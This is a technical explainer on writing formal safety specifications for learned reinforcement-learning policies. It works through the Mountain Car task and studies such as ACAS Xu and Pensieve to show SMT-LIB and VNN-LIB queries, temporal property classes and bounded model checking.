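# Writing down safety properties of learned policies: SMT queries, temporal logics and languages embedded in Python

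## What has to be written down before a learned policy can be called safe?

Reinforcement learning trains a program to make a series of decisions. The program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. Training produces a policy, which is a function that maps an observed state to an action. Today this function is usually a neural network. Inspecting the network's weights does not directly show whether it will ever do something dangerous, and test runs cover only the situations that happen to come up.

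A formal verification tool takes a policy and a precise statement of what the policy must do, and either proves the statement or produces a case where it fails. Someone first has to write that statement in a form a machine can read. It can be a query for a logic solver, a formula in a temporal logic (a logic with operators such as "always" and "until"), or a short script in a language that borrows Python's syntax. These notations look quite different, but they are based on the same few concepts.

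### Mountain Car

Mountain Car is a small benchmark task that goes back to Andrew Moore's PhD thesis of 1990. A car sits at the bottom of a valley and has to reach a flag on the right-hand hill. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it must first climb the left slope to gain momentum. The state consists of two numbers, position and velocity. At each step the policy picks one of three actions: push left (0), do nothing (1) or push right (2). The documentation of the standard version, Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car*, gives the equations that turn one state into the next:

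- next velocity = velocity + 0.001 × (action − 1) − 0.0025 × cos(3 × position)
- next position = position + next velocity

These equations are the environment's dynamics. The environment also clips position to the range from −1.2 to 0.6 and velocity to the range from −0.07 to 0.07, and a car that hits a wall stops immediately. Every episode starts with the car at rest at a position between −0.6 and −0.4. It ends when the car reaches the flag at 0.5 or after 200 steps.

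If the car is at rest at −0.5, a push to the right gives it a velocity of about 0.0008 and moves it to about −0.4992. The policy takes this new state as input and outputs the next action. The policy and environment form a closed loop, since each action changes the state that determines the next action. The resulting sequence of states and actions is called a trace.

The running example is a rule for this task from Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*: when position is in [−0.60, −0.40] and velocity is in [0.03, 0.07], the policy must not push left. In that region the car is crossing the valley floor at speed towards the flag, and pushing left reduces its momentum. The rule has the form "for every state x, if P(x) then Q(N(x))", where N is the network, the precondition P defines the states to which the rule applies,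 and the postcondition Q is the requirement on the output.

### Kinds of claim

| Class | What it claims | Mountain Car example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Something bad never happens | The policy never pushes left while the car crosses the valley floor fast to the right |
| Liveness | Something good eventually happens | The car reaches the flag sooner or later |
| Reachability | The trace gets to a goal set | From rest at −0.5, the car gets to 0.5 |
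| Avoidance | The trace never enters a bad set | The car never touches the left wall |
| Reach-avoid | The trace gets to the goal set without entering the bad set | The car gets to the flag without touching the left wall |
| Invariant | A condition is true in every reachable state | The position stays between −1.2 and 0.6 |
| Robustness | A small change in the input changes the output little or not at all | If a sensor misreads the position by up to 0.01, the policy still picks the same action |

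The exact distinction between safety and liveness comes from *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985). The paper treats a property as a set of infinite sequences of states, and a system has the property if every sequence it can produce is in the set. A property is a safety property if every sequence outside the set has a finite beginning that no continuation can turn into a sequence in the set. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning can be continued into a sequence in the set. A finite trace can therefore refute a safety property but never a liveness property. For example, a trace of a car rocking back and forth for a thousand steps doesn't refute the property that the car eventually reaches the flag, because it may still do so later.

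Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. "The car reaches the flag within 200 steps" is a safety property by Alpern and Schneider's definition, because a 200-step trace in which the car never reaches the flag is enough to refute it. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls such claims bounded, and claims with no step limit unbounded. It defines reachability as a probability, and avoidance as the complement of that probability. Mountain Car has no randomness after the start, so a policy that always takes the same action in the same state reaches the flag from a given state with probability 0 or 1.

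Reach-avoid has the form that Alpern and Schneider call "until". It is neither a safety property nor a liveness property, but combines a safety part (no wall before the flag) with a liveness part (the flag at some point). They prove that every property splits in this way. The split matters because the two parts need different proofs, as their follow-up, *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (1986), explains. A safety proof uses an invariant, while a liveness proof uses a well-foundedness argument, which in practice means finding a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever.

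An invariant is most useful when it is inductive, meaning that one step from any state that satisfies it always leads to another state that satisfies it. Many true invariants are not inductive. In Mountain Car, the fastest way to cross the valley floor to the right is to start from rest at the left wall and push right all the way, which the equations show gives a speed of about 0.062. So "between positions −0.6 and −0.4 the velocity never exceeds 0.065" is an invariant. But a car at −0.66 with velocity 0.07 also satisfies it, and one step later that car is at −0.59 with the same velocity, which violates it. The car never reaches that starting state in any episode, but a one-step argument cannot rule it out. The running rule, which covers velocities up to 0.07, also applies to states that never occur.

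### The parts of a specification

Yang and colleagues divide what has to be written into four kinds of condition and a demand:

- bounds on the state, such as the ranges of position and velocity;
- initial states, here a car at rest between −0.6 and −0.4;
- transitions, meaning how one state and action lead to the next state;
- other conditions that belong to this one property, for instance that no state repeats, which they use for liveness;
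- the demand itself.

Leaving out one of these changes what is proved. Suppose the claim is that a car starting from rest has a velocity of at most 0.01 after one step. With the transition equations, this is true of every policy, since a single step changes the velocity by at most 0.0035. Without them, a solver can choose any second state within the bounds, such as one with velocity 0.07, and report a violation. The bounds similarly exclude irrelevant states. If the running rule specified only "velocity at least 0.03", with no upper limit anywhere, the solver would have to consider a car with velocity 50. The network was never trained on such inputs, and a failure there would be irrelevant to the task.

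Adding a part where it does not belong can be worse, because then the proof succeeds. The running rule concerns a single decision at any moment of an episode. Every episode starts at velocity 0, so if the rule is restricted to the initial states, it covers no states and every policy passes. Yang and colleagues' general formula for safety attaches the initial-state condition to every step, while their formula for checking a fixed number of steps attaches it only to the first. Read literally for Mountain Car, the general formula covers only a car that never moves.

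A task's name also does not determine its transitions, so a proof about one version of the task is not a proof about another. *Verisig* (2018), which introduced a tool for verifying neural-network controllers, uses a version of Mountain Car with continuous actions. In this version, the engine's coefficient is 0.0015 instead of 0.001, and the car moves by its old velocity instead of its new one.

### One decision, or a whole run

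A policy that pushes right in every state obeys the running rule but never reaches the flag, because the engine is too weak. The rule covers one decision at a time, and satisfying a rule of this kind doesn't establish where a long series of acceptable decisions leads.

Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) call the two sorts of claim step-wise and multi-step in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*. Step-wise tools are more mature, largely because they need only the network and a set of inputs, not a model of the environment. At this level, safety and robustness can coincide. If the policy pushes right at the centre of the rule's region, the robustness claim that it does the same throughout the region implies the rule. But Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy that is robust at every step can still violate safety over a long run, because small errors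 compound.

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that issues turn advisories to unmanned aircraft, shows how large the gap can be between checking single decisions and checking whether aircraft collide. Its designers computed a very large table of advisories, and an early prototype compressed that table into 45 neural networks. Most verification work on these networks checked properties of a single decision, for example that the system commands a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, asked whether the two aircraft could come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to each advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, all of which favour the system. They rounded the states to a grid, worked backwards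 from the collisions, and replayed the resulting paths on the original networks without rounding.

Counterexamples usually turned up in less than a minute. In one, a faster aircraft approached from behind. The system's own aircraft was already moving clear, but the networks turned it back into the intruder's path. Such cases would have been hard to find by random testing. When the vertical separation was also shrinking, Bak and Tran's simulations produced about seven near-collisions in 150 million runs.

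They then narrowed the range of speeds in the specification. They proved the rounded system safe when the aircraft's own speed was between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, but between 950 and 1,000 they found a near-collision in the original system, at 964.1 feet per second. The dynamics and the safety requirement stayed the same, and changing the speed interval changed the result. A reader told that the system "has been proved safe" learns little without knowing the interval and that the proof covers only the rounded version.

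### Why the reward does not do this job

The designers of every policy of this kind have already written down what they want in the reward function. In Mountain Car, the reward is −1 per step until the car reaches the flag. This favors reaching the flag quickly, but it has no term for pushing left on the valley floor, which may add only a step or two.

Yang and colleagues found that policies with similar scores can differ in whether they satisfy a safety rule. Over 100 test episodes on Mountain Car, a policy from ordinary training averaged −103.8, and a policy trained with their method, which takes the rule into account, averaged −101.9. The spread between episodes was several times larger than that difference. Yet a verifier found that the ordinary policy breaks the rule and proved that the other keeps it. On Cart-pole, where the policy balances a pole on a moving cart, four policies all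 scored 500 with no variation, but only one satisfied the property its designers had written down.

A reward is also an average. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) adds that policies can collect reward in unintended ways, and that rewards are a poor way to express tasks with several stages. A specification can still include a reward if it sets a threshold and states where that threshold must hold. Continuous Mountain Car counts as solved when a policy averages a reward of at least 90 over 100 consecutive trials. *Verisig* replaced this with the stricter claim that the reward is at least 90 from every starting position. The tool proved the claim for starting positions between −0.59 and −0.40, 95% of the range, but not for the rest, and a run from −0.6 ended with a reward of 88. The car still got up the hill, so the violation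 is minor, but the average would have hidden it.

### Verification, validation and the people involved

Verification checks that a system meets its specification, while validation checks that the specification describes what people want. The running rule shows why validation needs a person. A car at −0.6 with velocity 0.03 is in a corner of the region where the rule forbids a push to the left. By the equations, even if this car pushes right at every step, it stalls at around 0.2, well short of the flag, and has to roll back for another run-up. Deciding whether an early push to the left is a mistake there requires a judgement about the task, which a verifier doesn't make when it proves or refutes the rule.

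Some defects in a specification can be found without asking anyone what was intended. Pezze and Young, in a textbook chapter on verification and validation, note that a specification may be ambiguous or inconsistent, requiring two things that cannot both be true. A specification that is consistent and unambiguous but requires the wrong thing is a harder problem. Rozier (2016), writing about aerospace and other autonomous systems, considers specification arguably the biggest bottleneck and cites the rule "garbage in, garbage out".

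The terminology varies. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) uses "safety validation" for finding violations of a property and estimating how likely they are, a process that takes the property as given. *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems* reports that many companies use "requirements" for what researchers call behavioural specifications, and "specification" for a high-level description of the software itself.

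Such differences matter because people with different expertise have to agree on one text. Domain experts know which situations are dangerous, reinforcement-learning engineers know what the numbers in the state mean and which ranges appeared in training, and verification specialists know what a tool can handle and what its results cover. In the aircraft study, the 500-foot limit comes from domain knowledge, the speed ranges from the networks' training, and the rounding from the verifiers. Yang and colleagues designed their own property language with the engineers in mind. They found solver formulas closer to pseudocode than to a programming language, and chose Python's syntax because people who train policies already use it.

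## How is a demand on a single decision written for a solver?

The rule that a Mountain Car policy must not push left while the car crosses the valley floor applies to infinitely many states, because position and velocity can take any value in their ranges. A solver can check all of these states at once because it works with the inequalities that define them.

### Satisfiability modulo theories

A logical formula is satisfiable if some choice of values for its variables makes it true. When every variable is either true or false, a program called a SAT solver can search for such a choice. Satisfiability modulo theories, or SMT, extends the search to formulas about numbers and other data. Barrett and Tinelli define it in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* as the problem of deciding whether a first-order formula is satisfiable with respect to a logical theory. The theory defines what the formula's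 symbols mean. In linear real arithmetic, for example, the variables are real numbers that can be added, multiplied by constants and compared.

Many SMT solvers pair a SAT solver with a separate solver for the theory. Suppose the formula is "(position ≥ 0.5 or velocity ≥ 0.03) and position ≤ 0 and velocity ≤ 0.02". The search could go like this:

1. The SAT solver treats the four comparisons as plain letters, (A or B) and C and D, and proposes making A, C and D true.
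2. The arithmetic solver rejects the proposal, since no position is both at least 0.5 and at most 0. It adds the condition that A and C cannot both be true.
3. The SAT solver proposes B, C and D instead. The arithmetic solver rejects this too, since no velocity is both at least 0.03 and at most 0.02, and adds the condition that B and D cannot both be true.
4. No proposal is left, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

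In practice, solvers check partial proposals instead of waiting for complete ones (Monniaux, 2017, *A Survey of Satisfiability Modulo Theory*). They usually decide linear real arithmetic with an exact version of the simplex method from linear programming.

A neural network fits this scheme if it consists of weighted sums and ReLU units, as many policies do. A ReLU unit outputs max(0, z), so either z ≥ 0 and the output is z, or z ≤ 0 and the output is 0. Each case is linear, and the SAT solver handles the "or". But each unit can double the number of combinations of cases. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, note that the verification problem is NP-complete even for simple networks, so nobody knows an algorithm that solves every instance in polynomial time.

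SMT solvers share an input language, SMT-LIB, which Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli (2026) define in *The SMT-LIB Standard*. Take a toy policy that scores the three actions as −velocity (push left), 0 (do nothing) and velocity (push right), and picks the highest score. It always pushes in the direction the car is already moving. This script checks it against the running rule:

```
(declare-const position Real)
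(declare-const velocity Real)
(declare-const left Real)
(declare-const idle Real)
(declare-const right Real)

(assert (= left (- velocity)))
(assert (= idle 0.0))
(assert (= right velocity))

(assert (and (>= position (- 0.60)) (<= position (- 0.40))))
(assert (and (>= velocity 0.03) (<= velocity 0.07)))
(assert (and (>= left idle) (>= left right)))
(check-sat)
```

Operators come before the things they apply to, so `(>= left idle)` means left ≥ idle. Each `declare-const` introduces an unknown, each `assert` adds a condition, and `check-sat` checks whether some choice of values meets all the conditions. According to Microsoft's guide to its solver Z3, the answer can be `sat`, `unsat` or `unknown`. After `sat`, the command `get-model` retrieves the values. Here the answer is `unsat`, because the score for pushing left can reach 0 only if the velocity is 0 or less, and velocities in the region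 start at 0.03.

### Why the query describes a violation

The script's last condition is that the policy does push left, which is the opposite of what the rule demands. The rule has the form "for every x, if P(x) then Q(N(x))", but a solver looks for a single choice of values, so it answers questions that begin with "is there". Negating the rule turns it into such a question:

- The rule fails if it is not the case that, for every x, P(x) implies Q(N(x)).
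- That is the same as saying that there is an x for which P(x) is true and Q(N(x)) is false.

SMT languages can also express "for every" directly, but this makes queries harder to solve. According to SMT-LIB's website, specialised methods are efficient because they restrict the language, typically to formulas without quantifiers ("for every" and "there is"). *SMT Solver Outputs*, part of the documentation of another solver, cvc5, gives quantifiers as an example of what can cause the answer `unknown`.

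| Answer | What it means for the running rule |
|---|---|
| `unsat` | No state in the region makes the policy push left, so the rule holds |
| `sat` | The solver has found a counterexample, a position and velocity in the region at which the policy pushes left |
| `unknown`, or no answer in time | Nothing is proved either way |

A counterexample is a single state rather than a trace, so the car may never reach it. If the solver returns a velocity of 0.068, which is faster than the car can ever cross the valley floor, the network has a real defect, but it will not appear in any episode. The writer can lower the upper bound on velocity and run the query again.

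Negating a demand also swaps "and" and "or". "The policy must not push left" fails when left scores higher than doing nothing *and* higher than right. "The policy must push right" fails when right scores lower than left *or* lower than doing nothing. If someone writes "and" in the second case, the solver looks only for states where right scores lowest, and finding none proves a much weaker rule.

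### The rule as a VNN-LIB query

Writing a whole network into an SMT-LIB script is possible but clumsy. VNN-LIB, the common format of neural-network verifiers, keeps the network in a separate file. Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*, describe the design: the network is in ONNX, a widely used exchange format for trained models, and the property is in a language based on SMT-LIB. In version 1.0, variables that begin with X stand for the network's inputs and variables that begin with Y for its outputs. The running rule becomes:

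```
; where the car is
(assert (>= X_0 -0.60))
(assert (<= X_0 -0.40))

; how fast it is moving
(assert (>= X_1 0.03))
(assert (<= X_1 0.07))

; violation: push left has the highest score
(assert (>= Y_0 Y_1))
(assert (>= Y_0 Y_2))
```

The first four assertions are the precondition P, which restricts the position X_0 and the velocity X_1 to the region. The outputs Y_0, Y_1 and Y_2 are the scores for pushing left, doing nothing and pushing right, and the last two assertions negate the postcondition Q. Nothing in the file marks these two lines as bad behaviour. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that writers have to do the negation by hand because VNN-LIB only supports satisfiability queries. Demarchi and colleagues, however, explain the output condition as a "safe zone", such as an acceleration between −3 and 1 for a cruise-control network. A writer who follows that description would assert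 the safe outputs, and the solver would then search for an input that produces safe behaviour instead of a violation.

With `>=`, a tie counts as a violation. If the region started at velocity 0, the toy policy would give all three actions a score of 0 there, and the solver would return that state. Whether the policy actually pushes left in that state depends on the code that picks the action. NumPy's `argmax` returns the first of several equal maxima, and pushing left is action 0, so the query is exact with that function. In a rule against pushing right, which is action 2, the same `>=` would flag ties where `argmax` picks another action. Using `>` would miss any violation that occurs at a tie, so `>=` is the more cautious choice even though it can raise false alarms.

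The ACAS Xu aircraft networks select the advisory with the lowest score, rather than the highest. The documentation for CAISAR, a verification platform, uses property 3 of that system as an example. The property requires that if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, at a distance between 1,500 and 1,800, the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest. An input that meets these conditions violates the property if this score is less than or equal to each of the other four.

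### Inputs that were rescaled before training

Engineers often rescale inputs to a common range before training. The network then never sees a position of −0.6, and the query has to use the numbers that the network does see. Suppose the code maps both inputs to the range from 0 to 1:

- X_0 = (position + 1.2) / 1.8
- X_1 = (velocity + 0.07) / 0.14

The region of the rule is now X_0 from 1/3 to 4/9 and X_1 from 5/7 to 1. If the writer keeps the original numbers, the solver will still accept the query and answer it without warning. But translated back, the query describes a car between positions −2.28 and −1.92, beyond the left wall, moving left at almost full speed, so neither a proof nor a counterexample would apply to the intended region.

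Rounding also needs care because 4/9 has no finite decimal form. An upper bound of 0.4444 leaves out a thin strip of the region, while 0.4445 covers all of it. The writer can avoid both problems by undoing the scaling inside the query, as in `(>= (- (* 1.8 X_0) 1.2) -0.60)`, if the solver accepts arithmetic there.

Cordeiro and colleagues call the distance between meaningful quantities and the network's numbers the embedding gap. This gap can arise even without scaling, for example when an input encodes "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1. The exact condition is "X is 0 or X is 1", but every such "or" makes the search slower, so people commonly write 0 ≤ X ≤ 1 instead. The solver may then return a counterexample at X = 0.97, which corresponds to neither answer.

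The gap is hard to close automatically because a VNN-LIB query can only mention the network's own inputs and outputs. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey (2024), in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*, give the example of a property about two quantities, a and b, when the network's inputs are a + b and a − b. In SMT-LIB, a and b can be extra variables. In VNN-LIB, a has to be written as half the sum of the two inputs and b as half their difference. Their compiler solves the equations and makes these substitutions automatically.

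### What version 1.0 leaves undefined

VNN-LIB 1.0 became the standard format of VNN-COMP, the annual competition of neural-network verifiers. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, find four faults in it:

- It has no formal syntax. Different solvers accept variants of the language that are incompatible with one another.
- It covers one network with one input and one output. To compare two networks, people merge them into a single ONNX file. The file they verify is then not the one they deploy, and the solver cannot share what it learns about one copy with another.
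- It has no types. A writer cannot specify whether the numbers are exact real numbers or the rounded floating-point numbers that computers use.
- It has no semantics, meaning no definition of the mathematical problem that a query stands for. Without one, nobody can prove that a solver, or a tool that generates queries, is correct.

The missing types matter in practice because many solvers treat the network as a function on real numbers, while the deployed network rounds at every step. Cordeiro and colleagues cite work that found floating-point inputs that violate properties real-number verifiers had proved. Some counterexamples also turn out not to violate the property when the deployed network runs on them. For the running rule, rounding matters mostly where two scores are almost equal.

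They also criticise the format's length. A robustness property that takes one line of mathematics takes a couple of thousand lines in the format for an image classifier, because every pixel needs its own bounds. This is hardly a problem for a policy with two inputs, but it would be for one that takes camera images as input.

### Version 2.0

Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version in December 2025. A file now starts with the version number, followed by declarations of the networks and then the assertions. Without the version line, the running rule looks like this:

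```
(declare-network policy
  (declare-input X real [1,2])
  (declare-output Y real [1,3]))

(assert (>= X[0,0] -0.60))
(assert (<= X[0,0] -0.40))
(assert (>= X[0,1] 0.03))
(assert (<= X[0,1] 0.07))

(assert (>= Y[0,0] Y[0,1]))
(assert (>= Y[0,0] Y[0,2]))
```

The declaration introduces X as a tensor (an array of numbers) with one row and two columns, and Y as a tensor with one row and three columns. Indices start at 0, so `X[0,1]` is the velocity. The writer must give an index for every dimension, and the type rules reject an index outside the declared shape, such as `X[0,2]`. They also reject comparisons between numbers of different types.

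The query's writer chooses the names `policy`, `X` and `Y`. Whoever runs the solver specifies which ONNX file `policy` refers to, and the solver matches inputs and outputs by order. Engineers can therefore export the network again with different internal names without changing the query.

The type `real` lets the solver treat the network as a function on real numbers and signals that the result may not hold for the deployed network. With `float32`, the query is about the rounded arithmetic instead. Roy and colleagues included `real` so that existing solvers could still be used and the approximation would be explicit.

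Assertions can still use only "and", "or", six comparisons, addition, subtraction and multiplication. Because there is no "not" or "implies", the writer still has to push the negation down to the individual comparisons, for example by replacing "not Y_0 ≥ Y_1" with "Y_0 < Y_1". The declarations are more expressive than before. A network can now have several inputs and outputs, and a query can refer to values inside the network. A query can also declare several networks. The clause `equal-to` marks two of them as the same model, and `isomorphic-to` marks two with the same structure but different weights, such as a policy before and after retraining.

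Defining all this precisely was difficult because VNN-LIB depends on ONNX, which has no formal semantics and keeps changing. For example, Cordeiro and colleagues found that the ONNX documentation describes the convolution operator in a single sentence, without a formula. Roy and colleagues solve the problem with what they call a network theory, a list of what a model format must provide for VNN-LIB, including the available number types, the function that each model computes, and the meaning of arithmetic and comparison. They define VNN-LIB relative to this list. If a new release of ONNX adds a number type, only the network theory for that release has to change. The `real` queries also use a network theory, one in which `real` is the only number type.

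A query is then the question of whether, given these models, some choice of inputs makes every assertion true. Roy and colleagues wrote the entire standard in Agda, a programming language that also checks proofs. This rules out inconsistencies between the syntax and the semantics, and gives others a basis for machine-checked proofs about solvers. It does not establish that the software running an ONNX file computes the function that the network theory assigns to that file.

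The team has released parsers for C++, Python and Julia, and Daggitt reports that they run between 2 and 1,000 times faster than those in some existing solvers. VNN-COMP included both versions of the format in its introductory session in January 2026, and Roy and colleagues wrote that the 2026 competition would use version 2.0 benchmarks.

### Properties that compare two runs

The running rule names a forbidden action. Other expectations concern how the action should change when the state changes. On the valley floor, for instance, one might expect that a policy which pushes a car to the right will not push it to the left when the car is moving slightly faster to the right. This is a monotonicity property. It involves two evaluations of the same policy, so the query declares the network twice:

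```
(declare-network slower
  (declare-input A real [1,2])
  (declare-output B real [1,3]))

(declare-network faster
  (equal-to slower)
  (declare-input C real [1,2])
  (declare-output D real [1,3]))

; same position, velocity higher by at most 0.01
(assert (and (>= A[0,0] -0.60) (<= A[0,0] -0.40)))
(assert (and (>= A[0,1] -0.07) (<= C[0,1] 0.07)))
(assert (== C[0,0] A[0,0]))
(assert (>= C[0,1] A[0,1]))
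(assert (<= (- C[0,1] A[0,1]) 0.01))

; violation: right for the slower car, left for the faster
(assert (and (>= B[0,2] B[0,0]) (>= B[0,2] B[0,1])))
(assert (and (>= D[0,0] D[0,1]) (>= D[0,0] D[0,2])))
```

A counterexample is now a pair of states. Neither state's decision needs to be wrong on its own, and the writer of the property does not have to know which one is right.

Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, studied such properties on policies that control computer networks. Earlier work in that field had mostly checked point properties, which fix the state to concrete values and allow at most small changes around them. An example concerns Pensieve, a policy that picks the quality of the next few seconds of a streamed video. If the playback buffer is nearly empty and the recent download speed has one specified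 low value, Pensieve must not pick the highest bitrate. A point property covers very little, and someone has to think of the right point. Zangooei and colleagues let the state range over a whole region and compare the policy's action in each state with its action in a nearby one. Their general form is:

for every state x in the region and every allowed change s, f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d

Here π(x) is the policy's action in state x, f measures the difference between the two actions, and d is the tolerance. For robustness, every input may change by up to ε in either direction, and f is the size of the difference. For monotonicity, only the chosen input changes, in one direction, and f is the change of the action in the unwanted direction. If the action should rise with the input, f is π(x) − π(x + s). The paper's general definition reverses this subtraction, which would forbid rises instead of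 drops, but its explanation in words is correct.

Verifiers cannot easily handle "the action with the highest score" when that action varies across the region. Zangooei and colleagues' tool, diffRL, therefore lists every forbidden pair of actions and writes one query for each, like the right-then-left query above. The property fails exactly when at least one query is satisfiable. With n ordered actions and a ban on drops of d levels or more, there are (n − d)(n − d + 1)/2 pairs. Mountain Car has one pair if only the jump from right to left is forbidden, and three if every drop is. Pensieve has six bitrates, so d = 3 gives six pairs. The paper lists these six, although its text describes a violation as a change of *more than* d levels, which would leave only three.

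### What the checks found

| Policy | Task | Inputs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | Picks the bitrate of the next video segment | 25 | 6 bitrates |
| CMARS | Assigns radio resources to groups of mobile users | 19 | 15 or 30 levels |
| Aurora | Adjusts the rate at which a sender transmits data | 9 | Continuous |

Zangooei and colleagues ran the queries on three verifiers, with a limit of 600 seconds per query. Marabou is based on SMT. Gurobi, a mixed-integer programming solver, represents the two cases of a ReLU unit with a variable that is 0 or 1. Alpha-Beta-CROWN computes bounds on the outputs and splits the region when the bounds are too loose. In each case study, the inputs could change by up to ε = 0.01.

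In the most striking counterexample, a change of only 0.001 in the inputs moved the allocation of a CMARS policy with 30 levels from 3 units to 29 while the network was lightly loaded. Adding a layer did not help. For the two-layer policy with 15 levels, Gurobi settled all 56 robustness queries and found 14 violations. For the three-layer version, Marabou found 41 violations and could not settle the other 15 queries.

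The researchers compared two Pensieve networks, one with 103,174 parameters and one with 27,142. The two earned nearly identical rewards during training, but the solver left about 45% fewer queries undecided for the smaller one. As training went on, the larger network broke the rule "more download speed must not lower the bitrate" less often, but some queries that the solver had found safe became unsafe again. A proof therefore applies only to the exact version of the network that the solver checked.

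Using several verifiers made a large difference. Only Gurobi and Alpha-Beta-CROWN could handle Pensieve's structure. For the larger network, about 60% of the queries settled in time were settled by only one of the two.

The Aurora results depend heavily on the size of the region. All three verifiers proved all three properties when each input was confined to the middle 70% of its range. On the full ranges, Gurobi found a violation of every property, and the other two verifiers ran out of time. Aurora has nine inputs, so the proofs cover only about 4% of the full volume (0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04). The policy may spend much of its time in that 4%, but the study did not measure this. The Aurora network was also a version retrained with ReLU units, because many verifiers cannot handle the original's activation function.

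Zangooei and colleagues stress that these properties check safety and do not measure how well a policy performs. For example, a network that always outputs the same action is perfectly robust and monotone. They wrote all the properties themselves from expert knowledge and leave finding properties automatically to future work.

### What such a query cannot express

A VNN-LIB query contains a single "there is", and a writer can check a single "for every" claim by querying its negation. A query cannot mix the two. For example, it cannot express the claim that for every position on the valley floor there is some velocity at which the policy pushes right. The negation, that there is a position at which for every velocity the policy does not push right, still contains both. Daggitt and colleagues explain that this limit comes from the solvers as well as the syntax, since both deal only with satisfiability,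 and their own higher-level language has the same restriction.

The queries above also leave out the environment. They contain no equation for how position and velocity change after a push. Version 2.0 can connect the input of one copy of the policy to the input of another, which is the basis for queries over several steps. But its arithmetic has no cosine, which Mountain Car's equations need, so whoever writes the query would have to approximate the slope of the hill.

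The format also has no way to express time. Demarchi and colleagues describe the property language as expressive, "albeit with no temporal structure", and suggest that networks with memory may require an extension.

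## How are "never" and "eventually" written as solver queries over many steps?

A query about several decisions in a row contains one copy of the policy for each decision, plus constraints that link each state and action to the next state. Verification researchers call this unrolling.

### Unrolling the policy

The running rule forbids any push to the left while the car crosses the valley floor at speed. A weaker rule might tolerate one such push but not a second one at the next step. Without its version line, a VNN-LIB 2.0 query for a violation of the weaker rule looks like this:

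```
(declare-network now
  (declare-input A real [1,2])
  (declare-output B real [1,3]))

(declare-network next
  (equal-to now)
  (declare-input C real [1,2])
  (declare-output D real [1,3]))

; first state: crossing the valley floor fast
(assert (and (>= A[0,0] -0.60) (<= A[0,0] -0.40)))
(assert (and (>= A[0,1] 0.03) (<= A[0,1] 0.07)))

; transition after a push to the left
(assert (>= (- C[0,1] A[0,1]) -0.00191))
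(assert (<= (- C[0,1] A[0,1]) -0.00043))
(assert (== C[0,0] (+ A[0,0] C[0,1])))

; violation: push left both times
(assert (and (>= B[0,0] B[0,1]) (>= B[0,0] B[0,2])))
(assert (and (>= D[0,0] D[0,1]) (>= D[0,0] D[0,2])))
```

The three transition lines model the environment. VNN-LIB has no cosine, so the query replaces the slope term, −0.0025 × cos(3 × position), with its range over the region, which is about −0.00091 to 0.00057. Adding the −0.001 from the push gives the two bounds on the change in velocity. The violation fixes the first action here, but most queries leave the action open and need one case per action, joined by "or".

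With these bounds, the solver can combine a position with a slope from somewhere else in the region. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) recommends this kind of approximation when the exact transition is too complex. Its transition constraints allow every step the real system can take, and possibly some it can't. If the solver finds no violation, the real system has none either. But a counterexample may contain an impossible step and so be spurious.

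Their tool, whiRL, builds such queries automatically. The user supplies the network, bounds on its inputs, the initial states, the transition constraints, a definition of bad or good states, and the depth k. whiRL merges k copies of the network into a larger one and passes it to the verifier Marabou. An earlier tool from the same group, Verily, used the same formulas. Kazak, Barrett and colleagues (2019) presented it in *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems* as, to the best of their knowledge, the first formal verification framework for deep reinforcement learning.

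Both tools target controllers for computer systems and networks, whose inputs often contain a sliding window of recent measurements. In the tools' version of Aurora, the policy that adjusts a sender's data rate, the input covers the last ten measurements. Consecutive inputs therefore share nine measurements, which greatly reduces the number of sequences to search.

### "Never", up to a fixed depth

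Let I(x) mean that x is an initial state, T(x, y) that the system can move from x to y in one step, and B(x) that x is bad. The query for "the system never enters a bad state", up to depth k, is:

∃ x₁, …, xₖ: I(x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ (B(x₁) ∨ … ∨ B(xₖ))

∃ means "there are", ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". The policy is part of T because its action helps determine the next state. It can also be part of B if a state counts as bad because of what the policy does there.

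This method is bounded model checking, which Biere, Clarke and colleagues introduced in 1999. The usual procedure starts with a small k and increases it until the solver finds a violation or time runs out. If time runs out, the strongest possible result is "Bad state unreachable up to n steps" (Tripakis, 2019, *Bounded Model Checking*).

Such a result can be of little use. Suppose someone checks the running rule on whole episodes of Mountain Car, which start at rest. The rule begins to apply at a velocity of 0.03, and the velocity changes by at most 0.0035 per step, so the car needs at least nine steps to get there. A proof at depth 9 covers only the first nine states and the eight steps between them, so every policy passes, including one that always pushes left.

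Mountain Car episodes end after 200 steps, so a proof at depth 200 would cover every episode. But the network of Yang and colleagues has two layers of 256 units, and 200 copies would have 102,400 units. Eliyahu and colleagues note that the worst-case effort for a network with n units rises from 2ⁿ to 2ᵏⁿ when the query contains k copies of it. Aurora's network in their study had only 48 units. For one of its properties, the queries took seconds up to depth 3, minutes up to depth 6 and hours at depths 7 and 8. At depth 9, the solver returned no answer within 24 hours.

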